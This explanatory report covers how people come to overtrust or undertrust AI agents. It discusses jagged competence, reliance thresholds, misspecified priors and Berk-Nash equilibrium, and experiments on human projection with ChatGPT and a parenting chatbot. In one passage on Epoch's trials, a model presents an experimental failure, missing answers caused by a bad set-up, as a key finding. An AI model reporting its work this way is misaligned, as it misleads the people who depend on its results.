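# Wrong beliefs about what AI agents can do: how overtrust and undertrust arise, persist and cost

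## What it means to hold a wrong belief about an AI agent

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that works through a task in several steps on someone's behalf. It may search files, write and run code, or send messages before it returns a result. Users decide whether to give an agent a task based on how likely they think it is to succeed. They overtrust the agent when they overestimate how often it succeeds at that task, and undertrust it when they underestimate this.

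Researchers have found many cases of both overtrust and undertrust. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites evidence that people who get bad advice from an AI can end up with a third of their former accuracy and double the confidence. It also cites work from 2019 that included laboratory and field studies with more than 57,000 participants. Consumers in that work discounted an algorithm's advice on tasks they saw as subjective, even though algorithms often do better than people at those tasks. One person can easily make both mistakes about the same agent, because it may be excellent at one kind of work and poor at another.

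### Competence profiles

An agent's competence profile is its probability of success on each kind of task. Suppose an agent gets 95% of spreadsheet analyses and 45% of leaflet designs right. If it does equal numbers of each, its average is 70%, which is far from its success rate on either job.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, describes such profiles as having "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error, and notes that a small change in phrasing or formatting can flip the result. The usual word for the pattern is "jagged", which *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026), citing Gans, attributes to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. People have strengths and weaknesses too, but everyone has a lifetime's practice in guessing from one thing a person can do what else they can probably do. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that this practice misleads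 people about AI because current models lack some of the abilities behind human performance, such as monitoring one's own work while doing it. As a result, it argues, human intuitions about how AI behaviour carries over from task to task are "dramatically off the mark".

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur, had become the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026).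 Williams also raised the possibility that models like Claude might still struggle to plan a wedding.

That same month Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the results of giving six recent models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines scores from many standard tests, but on Epoch's own tasks Fable averaged 82% of the employee standard and Astra 65%.

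A score of 65% does not mean that a model can do two-thirds of a job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which the leading models also scored 65%, but every task would have been sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worse on tasks that called for judgment. Sometimes their performance differed between tasks that sound the same. Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. But when the same model had to design a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples to follow, the result was cluttered.

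Overall rank can mislead even someone who is only choosing between models. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, took first place on Epoch's index with 166 points and set a record in mathematics. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it scored 164 in software engineering, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1, which it had beaten overall.

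AI models lack some abilities that few people would think to check. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) contains 85 picture puzzles that take several seconds of looking back and forth, such as following a rope through its crossings or counting separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. Three human participants averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best model in the test, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Coding agents that could write and run their own image-analysis programs did better, solving between 24.7% and 50.6%. The companies behind these two models have since released newer ones, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

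In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship who used Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, thinks the gaps in AI ability have also changed in kind. He found that they are no longer simple errors and have more to do with taste and judgment. In one test, the model had to turn a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941 into one people would enjoy. Its first version was accurate but joyless. It could fix each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it noticed none of them by itself. Mollick remarks that gaps like these are harder to describe. That presumably makes it harder to hold correct beliefs about them.

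At present, an expert can hardly read off an AI system's competence profile by looking inside it. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* points out that in a large system, researchers rarely know which intermediate quantities a task requires or whether the system computes them. The paper therefore uses a small artificial task with two layers, the second of which depends on sums computed in the first. Networks trained only on the second layer learned a patchy version of the first, and this patchiness explained only part of where they failed, even though the researchers knew every rule of the task.

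What agents can do also changes over time. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often human judges rate the result at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in the summer of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 that November gave a figure of 41.3%. Anyone who formed an accurate belief in the autumn of 2025 and never updated it would now badly undertrust the best agents on this kind of work.

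### When a wrong belief leads to a wrong decision

Not every wrong belief does damage. Let *p* be the probability that the agent succeeds at a task, *S* the value of a success, *F* the value of a failure (usually negative), and *A* the value of the alternative, which is often doing the task oneself. Handing the task over has an expected value, meaning an average over many repetitions, of

*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F*.

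This is greater than *A* exactly when

*p* > (*A* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

The right-hand side is the reliance threshold, the probability of success above which handing the task to the agent is worth more than the alternative.

Suppose an agent's success at a task gains 100, its failure loses 300, and doing the task oneself gains 60. Delegating is better only if the agent's chance of success is above (60 + 300) / (100 + 300), or 0.9. The threshold is this high because a success gains only 40 more than doing the task oneself, while a failure leaves one 360 worse off, so it takes nine successes to make up for one failure.

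A person who knows these values but not the true success rate will compare the threshold with their estimate of that rate. The welfare loss is the difference in expected value between the decision they make and the one they would make with correct beliefs.

| True rate | Believed rate | Value the person expects from the agent | True value of using the agent | Decision | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
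| 0.80 | 0.95 | 80 | 20 | Use the agent | 40 |
| 0.97 | 0.85 | 40 | 88 | Do it oneself | 28 |
| 0.92 | 0.99 | 96 | 68 | Use the agent | 0 |

A person who thinks an agent succeeds 95% of the time when the true rate is 80% over-relies on it, getting 20 on average instead of the 60 their own work would have brought. A person who thinks the rate is 85% when it is 97% under-relies, doing the work themselves for 60 when using the agent would have brought 88 on average. A person who thinks the rate is 99% when it is 92% overtrusts the agent but loses nothing, because both rates are above 90% and a correct belief would have led to the same choice.

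When a decision is wrong, the loss is (*S* − *F*) times the distance between the true rate and the threshold, in this case 400 × |*p* − 0.9|. The believed rate matters only for which side of the threshold it falls on, so the size of an error in belief is a poor guide to the loss it causes. Someone who believes an agent succeeds 10% of the time when it actually succeeds half the time is off by 40 percentage points but loses nothing, because both rates are below the threshold. Believing 0.91 when the true rate is 0.85 is an error of only six points, but it leads to a loss of 20 on every task.

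*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker whose AI succeeds 65% of the time and who misjudges that rate by five percentage points. Believing the rate is 70% can lead the worker to over-rely on the AI. If the worker believes it is 60%, they do the job by hand in a wider range of situations, which can also prevent delegation that would have done harm.

A person has to judge more than the agent's success rate. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier models of reliance that have three inputs: how often the person thinks the AI is correct, how often they think they are correct themselves, and what they think is at stake. A mistake about any of these can cause the same harm. Suppose the person in the example thinks their own work is worth 80 when it is really worth 60. Their threshold rises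 to 0.95, so they keep the task even though they know the agent succeeds 92% of the time, and they lose 8.

Stakes matter just as much. If a failure causes a loss of 20 instead of 300, the threshold for using the agent falls from 0.9 to two-thirds. Suppose an office manager knows only that the agent is right 70% of the time on average, not that it gets 95% of spreadsheet analyses and 45% of leaflets right. When a failure loses 300, she never uses the agent and gives up an average of 20 per spreadsheet. If the loss is only 20, she uses it for everything and loses an average of 26 per leaflet. The same belief therefore leads to under-reliance when the stakes are high and over-reliance when they are low.

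### Trust and reliance

Trust here means a belief about the agent, while reliance is an act, which is why Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish the two. They trace the terms for kinds of reliance to Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote in 1997 about automation. Parasuraman and Riley called excessive reliance on a machine misuse and insufficient reliance disuse, and treated the two as opposite failures. An example of misuse is an incident Ibrahim and colleagues mention, in which lawyers filed a court brief with six case citations that a language model had invented. Disuse would be ignoring a system's recommendations, including the accurate ones, after seeing it make a few mistakes.

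Overtrust need not lead to misuse, as the person who rated a 0.92 agent at 0.99 shows. People can also rely on an agent without trusting it much. A clerk at the end of a long day may accept an output they doubt because checking it would take the evening. Ibrahim and colleagues count saving time and reducing workload among the reasons for relying that are separate from trust. In the formula, the clerk puts a low value on the alternative. Whether that is an error depends on whether the formula uses the clerk's values or those of the customer who receives the result.

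Many researchers use the word "overreliance" whenever a person adopts an output that turns out to be wrong. This definition is convenient in experiments, where each answer is either right or wrong, but it does not separate bad decisions from bad luck. If the threshold for delegating a task is a 90% chance of success, a person who gives it to an agent that succeeds 97% of the time has decided correctly, even if the agent fails. Under the threshold definition, overreliance means using the agent when the alternative has the higher expected value, regardless of how the particular case turns out.

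### Priors that experience can correct and priors that it cannot

A person's believed rate starts from a prior, which is what they believe about the agent before seeing how it performs, and changes as they see results. The standard rule for how it should change is Bayesian updating, in which the person multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the result if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the products so that they add up to one.

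Suppose the office manager has two hypotheses about how often the agent succeeds at spreadsheets. She gives a 90% chance to a success rate of 60% and a 10% chance to the true rate, 95%. One success raises her confidence in the true rate only from 10% to 15%. After three or four weeks of ordinary work, in which the agent gets nineteen of twenty spreadsheets right, her confidence reaches 99%, even though her prior was badly wrong.

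A forecast about mathematics shows how evidence can overturn a low prior. Williams writes that superforecasters, people with a strong record at prediction, had put the chance at 10% that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. The Millennium problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. The later computer-checked proof does not show that the 10% estimate was wrong, since things with a 10% chance do happen. Because the estimate was above zero, a forecaster who learned of the proof could move to near certainty at once.

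*Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2018) defines a misspecified prior as one that assigns probability zero to the true state of the world. Zero times anything is zero, so no number of results can raise that probability.

A person can hold such a prior without being dogmatic, just by overlooking a possibility. Suppose the manager accepts that the agent's success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, but assumes it is the same for every task. She then never considers the true profile, which is 95% on spreadsheets and 45% on leaflets. If she gives the agent an even mix of both, her belief settles at 70%, the single rate that best fits the results, and more results make her surer of it. Separate tallies for the two jobs would expose the problem within weeks, but she has no reason to keep them because she assumes the agent is equally good at both.

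Her own choices also affect what she learns. If she gives the agent only spreadsheets, she sees 95% success and concludes that it would do as well with leaflets. If she gives it both and a failure costs 20, the 70% success she observes is above her threshold of two-thirds, so she carries on, and each month's results match what she already believes. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) named this kind of stable situation, in which a person acts optimally on whichever of their possible beliefs best fits the results of their own actions.

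Results can therefore fail to correct a belief for two reasons. The first is that a person may not see them. People who undertrust an agent may never give it the task that would show they are wrong, and a failure can pass for a success if there is no feedback, meaning information from outside the agent on whether its output was correct. In Epoch's earlier round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with such a tight limit on output length that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models under test. A reader who did not check the set-up would have counted this as a success. The second reason is that a person may see every result accurately but interpret it using a wrong model of the agent, as the manager does with her 70%. More feedback helps with the first problem but not with hers, because she already has plenty and has not considered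 that spreadsheets and leaflets might need separate numbers.

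## Judging AI by what people find difficult: mathematics problems and a parenting chatbot

The office manager assumed that an agent is equally good at every task. Someone who thought about it more might expect it to do well on tasks that people find easy and badly on tasks they find hard. The economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) call this habit human projection in *Human Learning about AI Performance*. It also includes assuming that tasks that are similar for people are similar for an AI.

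### Why an easy failure counts for so much

Their model starts from how people judge other people. Each person has some level of ability in a subject such as mathematics, and their chance of solving a problem rises with that ability and falls with the problem's difficulty. Designers of school tests use models of this kind to grade pupils. They also assume that a success is stronger evidence of high ability when the problem is harder, and that a failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the problem is easier.

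Suppose a teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong pupils solve 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak pupils solve 80% and 15%. Bayesian updating on one result gives these figures:

| What the teacher sees | Chance that the pupil is strong | Chance that the pupil solves another hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 38% |
| Solves an easy problem | 55% | 40% |
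| Solves a hard problem | 80% | 51% |
| Fails a hard problem | 32% | 29% |
| Fails an easy problem | 9% | 19% |

A teacher learns very little from seeing a pupil solve an easy problem, because most weak pupils can solve it too. But if the pupil fails it, their expected success on hard problems falls by half.

This is good reasoning about pupils. It can go wrong with an AI, because the person doing the reasoning has to decide which problems are easy for the AI and may use their own experience to do so. In the model, the difficulty they perceive is

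λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI),

where λ, the degree of projection, lies between 0 and 1. If a problem has a difficulty of 80 for people and 20 for the AI, someone with a λ of 0.5 treats it as a 50. Someone with a λ of 1 goes by human difficulty alone. They have then ruled out any AI that does equally well on problems people find easy and problems people find hard, so if the AI is like that, their prior is misspecified.

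Dreyfuss and Raux show that a careful person could arrive at this formula by starting with a guess centred on human difficulty and combining it with whatever imprecise information they have about the AI. The poorer the information, the more weight they give the guess and the higher λ is. People can therefore project without believing that machines think like people.

### Predicting ChatGPT's answers to school mathematics

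To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux first needed to know how well an AI did on different problems. They gave adults recruited online 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school test, ranging from fourth grade to high school, and measured each problem's difficulty by the percentage of people who got it wrong. The adults answered 67% correctly. ChatGPT 3.5 (August 2023 version) answered 82% correctly, and its success rate had no detectable relation to how difficult a problem was for people. ChatGPT was given each problem only once, so a weak relation could have gone undetected.

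In the main experiment, 222 people made predictions about a randomly chosen test-taker and 911 made predictions about ChatGPT. Neither group heard about the other. Each person tried ten problems and, for each one, gave the percentage chance that the test-taker or ChatGPT had got it right, with a small payment for accuracy. The instructions never mentioned difficulty, but people had a sense of how hard each problem was from trying it themselves.

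People's average prediction for ChatGPT, 80%, was very close to correct, but they expected its success to depend too much on how hard people find a problem. For each extra percentage point of people who failed a problem, predicted success fell by 0.67 points for a human test-taker and by 0.32 points for ChatGPT. Predictions for ChatGPT ran from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest, while its true success rate stayed close to 82%. People therefore overtrusted it on easy problems and undertrusted it on hard ones, which a survey that asked only for an overall rating would not have revealed.

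The slope for ChatGPT may have been only half as steep because people projected only in part. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest instead that people thought of ChatGPT as very good at mathematics, since a very good student's results also fall off slowly as problems get harder. In support, they point to the tenth of participants most optimistic about the human test-taker, whose predictions had a slope of 0.35. This evidence is only suggestive, because anyone who gives high predictions throughout has little room for a steep slope.

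The slopes are better evidence than another comparison in the study, which makes predictions about ChatGPT look worse than they were. Predictions about people explained 39% of the variation in how people did, while predictions about ChatGPT explained 0.2% of the variation in its answers. But the human result for each problem is an average over dozens of test-takers, while ChatGPT's is a single right or wrong answer, which is much harder to predict.

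Whether these errors would do harm depends on the alternative to ChatGPT. Suppose it is one of the human test-takers. On the hardest problems, participants expected success rates of about 65% for ChatGPT and 30% for a person. Anyone who went by those figures would choose ChatGPT and be right, since people solved only about 21% of the hardest tenth, so undertrust would do no harm. On the easiest problems, participants expected 90% for ChatGPT and 85% for a person, so they would choose ChatGPT again. But people solved about 95% of the easiest tenth, so this choice would produce roughly 13 more wrong answers per hundred problems than choosing a person. The two sets of predictions came from different participants, and nobody in this experiment had to choose, though Dreyfuss and Raux later had people make sixty such choices.

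The last part of the experiment tested how a single result changes people's predictions. Participants predicted whether the test-taker or ChatGPT would correctly answer one of the hardest problems, saw the result on a different problem, and then predicted again. Both groups reacted as the teacher in the table does. By the study's estimates, a success by ChatGPT on a hard problem raised predictions about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy problem lowered them about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

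The 13 points could also arise because people expect similar problems to turn out alike. Everyone was predicting a hard problem, so a person who reasoned this way would learn more from a success on a hard problem than on an easy one. But this can't explain the results for failures, because the same person would be more discouraged by a failure on a hard problem than on an easy one. Dreyfuss and Raux think people may do some of both, which would explain why the effect was smaller for failures.

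Since nobody saw more than one result, the experiment can't show whether these people had misspecified priors or merely wrong ones that more results would have corrected.

### A chatbot that answers the wrong question

People also judge a mistake by how understandable it is. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData, a website about pregnancy and parenting founded by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey uses a numerical measure of text similarity to find the prepared question closest to the user's, then shows the answer to that question. Staff have checked the answers, so when Dewey fails, it typically gives a good answer to a different question.

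One user asked which car seat was best, and Dewey explained where in the car to install one. Another asked for the best car seat to buy, and Dewey discussed brands of baby food. Neither answer is useful, but it is easier to imagine a person making the first mistake.

The researchers labelled about 2,200 real conversations by hand and found some 40 pairs like this. They asked parents to rate how useful each answer was, from 1 to 5, and to estimate how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question in the same way. In the car seat example, the median estimate of that likelihood was 13% for the answer about installation and 0.5% for the answer about baby food. The final list had five pairs, and in each the two answers had the same median usefulness rating but clearly different likelihood estimates.

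The experiment had 905 participants, who had young children, were expecting a child or were trying to conceive. Each read five conversations with Dewey. Dewey answered well in the first three and failed in the last two, with 451 participants seeing the more reasonable failures and 454 seeing the less reasonable ones. After each conversation, participants estimated the chance that Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7.

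Belief and trust fell in both groups, but among those who saw the unreasonable failures, belief fell 80% more and trust 75% more. After one failure, that group's estimates of Dewey's accuracy were about 14 percentage points lower than the other group's.

At the end, everyone chose between a link to Dewey and a link to more than 500 parenting articles. Among people who did not already know the website, 49% of those who had seen reasonable failures chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.4% of the first group (about fifteen people) and 0.9% of the second (about four) asked Dewey a question. Because these numbers are so small, the result for link choice is much more reliable.

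Dreyfuss and Raux argue that this reaction is misguided because Dewey's errors come from a similarity score, so people should learn nothing more about the chatbot's quality from how human an error looks. Both groups were also judging the same chatbot, so their average estimates can't both be right. But a match as strange as baby food for car seats could point to a worse score, and so to more failures in future. The experiment did not check this.

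The pairs were not perfectly matched for usefulness either. The median ratings were equal, but the more reasonable answer had a slightly higher average rating in all five pairs, by 0.14 to 0.57 points. None of these differences was statistically significant by itself, and the main results hold after adjusting for usefulness, so the mismatch probably explains little of the effect.

The parents who turned Dewey down may not have lost anything, since the articles were free and of good quality, and the study did not measure which option served people better. The study is stronger evidence that people lost trust unduly than that they were worse off for relying on Dewey too little.

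Human raters often score a model's answers during training. In an interview with Zaino (2025), in *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*, Raux suggested that AI companies could make these scores reflect how much each kind of mistake damages trust, as well as how often the answers are good. This might stop people from abandoning a useful chatbot after one odd reply.

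Making errors more human could also make them harder to notice. When one user asked Dewey how soon after having a baby it is safe to get pregnant again, Dewey replied that there is no set waiting period for resuming sex. Parents rated this as the more reasonable of two failures, but a tired reader could easily mistake it for an answer to the question. The other failure, about baby food, is unlikely to mislead anyone in this way. If developers made errors more human without making them rarer, they might replace some undertrust with overtrust.

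### Whether people always generalise this way

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a study of how people project their own preferences onto AI, describes related work by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan from 2024. They asked people to guess how an agent would perform on one task after seeing how it had done on another. People guessed well when the agent was human and poorly when it was a large language model. This result fits projection, but it would also fit any other rule of thumb that people have learned from dealing with each other, so it is weaker evidence of which rule they use.

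People also seem to expect an AI's abilities in different areas to be more closely correlated than a person's. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI. Those who got no feedback estimated the AI's score as 3 points higher than their own on average, and another person's as only 0.8 points higher.

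Kelly and colleagues then analysed the estimates with item response theory, a family of models of ability and difficulty used for school tests. They found that people expected an AI's abilities in different topics to be highly correlated and to vary less from topic to topic than a person's. Other workers saw the true scores after each set and adjusted their estimates, mostly within the first four to six sets. After all 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 points above people the researchers had chosen to be about equally accurate.

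This pattern differs slightly from the one in the mathematics experiment. People expect an AI to find the same things hard as they do within a subject, but they also expect an AI that is good at one subject to be good at all the others, which is close to the office manager's mistake. Both expectations follow from assuming that an AI has a single level of ability.

A more recent experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), tested directly whether errors on easy tasks put people off more than errors on hard ones, and mostly found that they did not. Participants, 577 US adults, saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on eight new diagrams,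 each worth 50 cents if the tool drew it correctly. If a bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price, the participant paid that price and used the tool, so the best strategy was to bid exactly what the chance was worth to them.

More errors led to lower bids, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The complexity of the diagrams mattered much less. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, errors on simple diagrams did more to lower participants' survey ratings of how useful they expected AI to be to them.

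This result weakens the case that projection changes what people do, but it is not strong evidence, for three reasons. First, bids barely responded even to the error rate. Five errors in ten instead of one makes an attempt worth 20 cents less on average, yet bids fell by only 6 cents. Second, participants had to write the prompts for the new diagrams, so their bids partly reflected how well they expected to do so. Third, the comparison averages over simple and complex diagrams. A person who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams might bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving the average unchanged.

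The participants had also seen ten results, roughly in order of difficulty, and then a summary, whereas people in the mathematics experiment saw only one result. Ten ordered results make it fairly easy to see what the tool does well and badly, and people have less need to assume that it finds the same things difficult as a person would. Anthis and colleagues similarly suggest that people may not mind if a tool's strengths differ from a person's, provided the pattern is clear. People aren't confused, for example, by a calculator that does arithmetic well but can't hold a conversation.

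People who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI did react more strongly to easy errors. After five errors, they bid less if the errors had been on simple diagrams. The researchers had not planned to test this, so the result needs repeating. If it holds up, projection may fade as people learn more about AI. The mathematics results might then apply less well today, because only 24% of the people in the ChatGPT group in 2023 said they had interacted with AI in any way.

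### When human difficulty is a good guide

ChatGPT 3.5 is now a very old model, and even in 2023 other chatbots showed different patterns of performance. Dreyfuss and Raux gave the same 414 problems to GPT-4 and to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. GPT-4 solved about 98% of the easiest problems and perhaps 90% of the hardest, though the evidence for a decline was weak. Bard clearly did worse on problems that people found harder, with its accuracy falling from about 74% on the easiest problems by roughly 0.3 percentage points for each extra point of difficulty.

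People's predictions for ChatGPT fell by 0.32 points for every point of difficulty. The same predictions for Bard would have been too optimistic overall but almost exactly right about how steeply performance fell with difficulty. The same belief about where a chatbot struggles was badly wrong for ChatGPT and fairly accurate for Bard, a rival from the same year, and an ordinary user had no obvious way to tell which chatbot it fit.

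GPT-4's results also suggest that projection leads to different mistakes as models improve. Once a model gets nearly every problem of some kind right, people can hardly overtrust it on the easy ones. A person who projects will then err mainly by keeping hard problems that they should hand over to the model.

That holds only within one kind of task. Across different kinds, evidence from 2026 shows that human difficulty can be a very poor guide. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, people solved nearly all of the picture puzzles and the best model solved about a tenth. In the same year, according to Williams, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Someone judging by how hard these two tasks are for people would have expected the opposite results. Epoch's trials with its own staff's work suggest a different distinction, between clearly defined tasks and tasks that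 call for judgment. This partly matches human difficulty, since people often find judgment hard too, but a long and intricate calculation can be well defined and still very hard for a person.

Dreyfuss and Raux do not say that people are irrational to project. Most users know little about how an AI works or what its developers trained it on, and their experience of other people is the best starting point they have. Projecting also lets them learn quickly, because they can use each result to judge every other task. Keeping a separate record for each kind of task avoids the error but takes far longer. Someone with twenty kinds of task who wants ten results for each needs two hundred results before they can decide, and some of the failures may be expensive.

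Human difficulty is a reasonable first guide to what an AI can do when one has seen little of the AI and can tolerate a few mistakes. Relying on this guide is riskiest for tasks that people find easy but where a failure would do serious harm, because projection makes people most confident there and so least likely to check the result.

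## Choosing between people and AI after sixty observed results

The people who predicted ChatGPT's answers to school mathematics saw only one result before revising their predictions. Someone who uses AI at work sees hundreds, which should be enough to learn that AI doesn't always struggle where people do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, examined whether people learn this. They first modelled an employer who expects AI to struggle with the same tasks as people and has unlimited time to learn from its results. This employer ends up using AI for everything or for nothing, even when AI is better than people at only some of the work. They then had participants choose between people and an AI sixty times, showing them the result after each choice.

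### Berk-Nash equilibrium

The model relies on Berk-Nash equilibrium, a stable state that Esponda and Pouzo described. In this state, a person's action is the best one given their belief, and no other belief they consider possible fits the results better. The belief doesn't have to be true. Nash equilibrium, in which everyone is right about what the others do, is a special case. In 1966, the statistician Berk studied where beliefs settle when the truth is not among the possibilities a person considers.

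Fudenberg (2024) lists ignoring regression to the mean as one application. Suppose a flying instructor criticises pupils after bad landings and praises them after good ones. Luck affects every landing, so pupils usually do better after a very bad landing and worse after a very good one, whatever the instructor says. An instructor who overlooks luck will conclude that criticism works and praise backfires. More lessons won't correct this belief, because the same pattern will keep appearing.

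Esponda and Pouzo measure how badly a belief fits with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a task that either succeeds or fails, with a true success rate *p* and a believed rate *q*, it is

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero when the belief is correct and grows as *q* moves away from *p*. If an AI solves 66% of problems, the divergence is about 0.04 for someone who believes the rate is 78% and about 0.42 for someone who believes it is 23%. These numbers show how quickly evidence builds up against a belief. It takes about a hundred results to make the true rate 40 times as well supported as 78%, but only about nine to do the same against 23%.

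For the general definition, let *x* be the person's action, *y* a possible result and *θ* a belief. *Q*(*y*|*x*) is the true probability of the result given the action, and *Q*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*x*) is the probability the person assigns to it if they hold belief *θ*. The divergence is then

*K*(*x*, *θ*) = Σ *Q*(*y*|*x*) ln(*Q*(*y*|*x*) / *Q*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*x*)),

added up over all possible results. An action *x*\* is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if there is a belief *θ*\* such that:

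- *θ*\* makes *K*(*x*\*, *θ*) as small as possible among the beliefs the person's model allows;
- *x*\* has the highest expected value for someone who believes *θ*\*.

The action appears inside the divergence because it affects which results the person sees. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026), a recent review of the field, starts from the statistics of learning with a wrong model and extends them to data that depend on the learner's own actions. An employer choosing which tasks to give an AI learns from data of this kind.

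### Why the employer uses AI for everything or nothing

In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, the employer has two kinds of task, one easy for people and one hard. She can give each kind to people or to an AI. She knows how often people succeed, sees the result of every task she gives the AI, and always picks whichever she thinks will succeed more often.

She also projects fully, meaning she assumes that the AI has a single level of ability and that a task's difficulty for people affects the AI's success rate in the same way it affects a person's. She therefore expects an AI with more ability than people to beat them at both kinds of task, and an AI with less ability to lose at both.

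Dreyfuss and Raux prove three things about this employer:

- Using AI for nothing is always an equilibrium.
- Using it for only one kind of task never is.
- Using it for everything is an equilibrium only if the AI is good enough. On a graph with one success rate on each axis, the AI's pair of rates must lie above a downward-sloping line that passes through people's pair.

In their experiment, people solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best choice is to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. The table shows what the employer would conclude from each starting point. It uses the logistic curve, a standard way in school testing to turn ability and difficulty into success rates.

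| Tasks she gives the AI | Success she sees | Success she expects on easy tasks | Success she expects on hard tasks | What she does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 66% | 96% | 66% | Uses the AI for everything |
| Easy only | 66% | 66% | 14% | Stops using the AI |
| Both | 66% on each | 90% | 42% | Carries on |
| Neither | None | Any figure fits | Any figure fits | Carries on if she expects the AI to do worse than people |

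She reaches opposite conclusions about the same AI depending on which tasks she gives it first. If she starts with the best choice, giving it only the hard tasks, it solves far more of them than people do. She then decides that it must have very high ability and gives it the easy tasks as well. If she starts by giving it the easy tasks, it does worse than people and she stops using it, although it would have nearly tripled her success on the hard ones.

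Once the AI does every task, she sees that it succeeds equally often on easy and hard ones. No level of ability in her model would produce equal rates, so she settles on the level that fits best, which implies success rates of 90% on easy tasks and 42% on hard ones. Both estimates are far from the AI's actual rates, but both are higher than people's rates, so she has no reason to stop using the AI.

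With the logistic curve, the line in the third result means that the AI's two success rates must add up to more than people's two rates. Here the AI's rates add up to 132 and people's to 101. A weaker AI that solves 70% of easy tasks and 25% of hard ones would total only 95, but it would still be slightly better than people at the hard tasks. If the employer tried it on those, she would be pleased and give it every task, then be disappointed by its results on the easy ones and stop using it altogether.

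Someone can go on never using AI even when it is better at every task. They see no results from it, so every belief about it fits what they have seen equally well, including the belief that it is useless. This part of the theorem doesn't depend on projection.

The model's weak point is that the employer never doubts her assumptions. After thirty easy tasks, she would expect about three failures from the AI and see about ten. Many real employers would suspect that something was wrong. Berk-Nash equilibrium describes the beliefs and choices a person settles on if they keep trusting their assumptions despite such a mismatch, so only an experiment can show how many people do keep trusting them.

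### How the employer responds as AI improves

Dreyfuss and Raux also consider an AI that improves over time. An employer with correct beliefs would at first not use it, then use it for some tasks, and eventually for all of them. An employer who projects starts using it later, and typically hands over too much when she does.

Suppose people succeed at 78% of easy tasks and 23% of hard ones, while an AI's success rate rises steadily and is always the same on both. The employer should start using the AI for hard tasks when its rate passes 23% and for easy ones when it passes 78%. If she projects, the rule about adding up the rates implies that she won't keep using it for long until its rate passes 50.5%, after which using it for everything is an equilibrium. She therefore uses it too little between 23% and 50.5%, and may use it too much between 50.5% and 78%. She could also wait past 50.5% to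 adopt it, because using it for nothing remains an equilibrium throughout.

Above 78%, using the AI for everything is the right decision, so the wrong belief does no harm. Leading models have probably passed this point in school mathematics. The belief can still do harm in work where AI is better than people at some tasks and worse at others, as in Epoch's tests of AI on its own staff's work.

### What each choice costs

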